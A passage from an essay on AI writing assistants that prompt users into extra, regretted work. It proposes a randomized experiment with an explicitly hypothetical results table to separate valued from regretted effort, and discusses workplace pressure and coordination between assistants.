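Developers already test whether their models follow instructions. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. The tests are meant to cover as much of the spec as possible with a small number of representative examples. A version of the memo case could be included to test whether the assistant says that the draft is ready and then does what the user asks, but it would not show whether the user is better off.

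A developer could find that out by randomly giving half its users the current assistant and half a version that lists extras separately and says when a draft is ready. A week later, the developer would remind users of the extra work they had done and how long it took, and ask whether they would do it again. Suppose the results were as follows.

| Extra work per user per week | Present assistant | New version |
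|---|---|---|
| Would do again | 20 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Would not do again | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Total | 50 minutes | 30 minutes |

With the new version, people would do slightly more of the work they value and much less of the work they regret. A company that looked only at usage would still keep the present assistant, because the new version reduces extra work by 40 percent. OpenAI says it intends to optimise its models' responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To act on that, it needs some measure that separates the work users value from the work they regret, because total time includes both.

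To check the answers, the developer should have the people who receive the documents rate them without knowing which assistant helped to write them. If the new version led to worse documents, its users may have saved time but left their readers worse off. The developer should also repeat the question after several months, because people's standards and their opinion of the extra work may have changed.

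The developer should also count how many people turn the new features off, without treating every such case as a failure. Someone who has tried both versions and prefers the one that keeps suggesting improvements has made an informed choice. A large difference between people's immediate ratings and their answers a week later would be more worrying, because it would mean the developer was training its models on the wrong ratings.

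### Pressure that one assistant can't remove

The project manager may have a good reason to polish her memo a fourth time if everyone else at her firm polishes theirs that much. Even if her assistant is right that the memo is fit for its purpose, it could misjudge how the memo will affect her reputation. In a rat race like Ana and Ben's, an assistant that persuaded only one of them to stop would leave that person worse off.

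An assistant can help more when the pressure a user feels comes from a mistake, such as a wrong guess about how soon a client wants a reply. The user's assistant could ask the client's assistant when an answer is needed. If the client has already said that Thursday is fine, the user can close her laptop without having to ask anyone herself. If the client does want an answer tonight, the assistant can only confirm that.

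Some of the design choices also work better for a whole team than for one person. If the firm holds everyone's replies until morning, for example, the project manager doesn't look slow.
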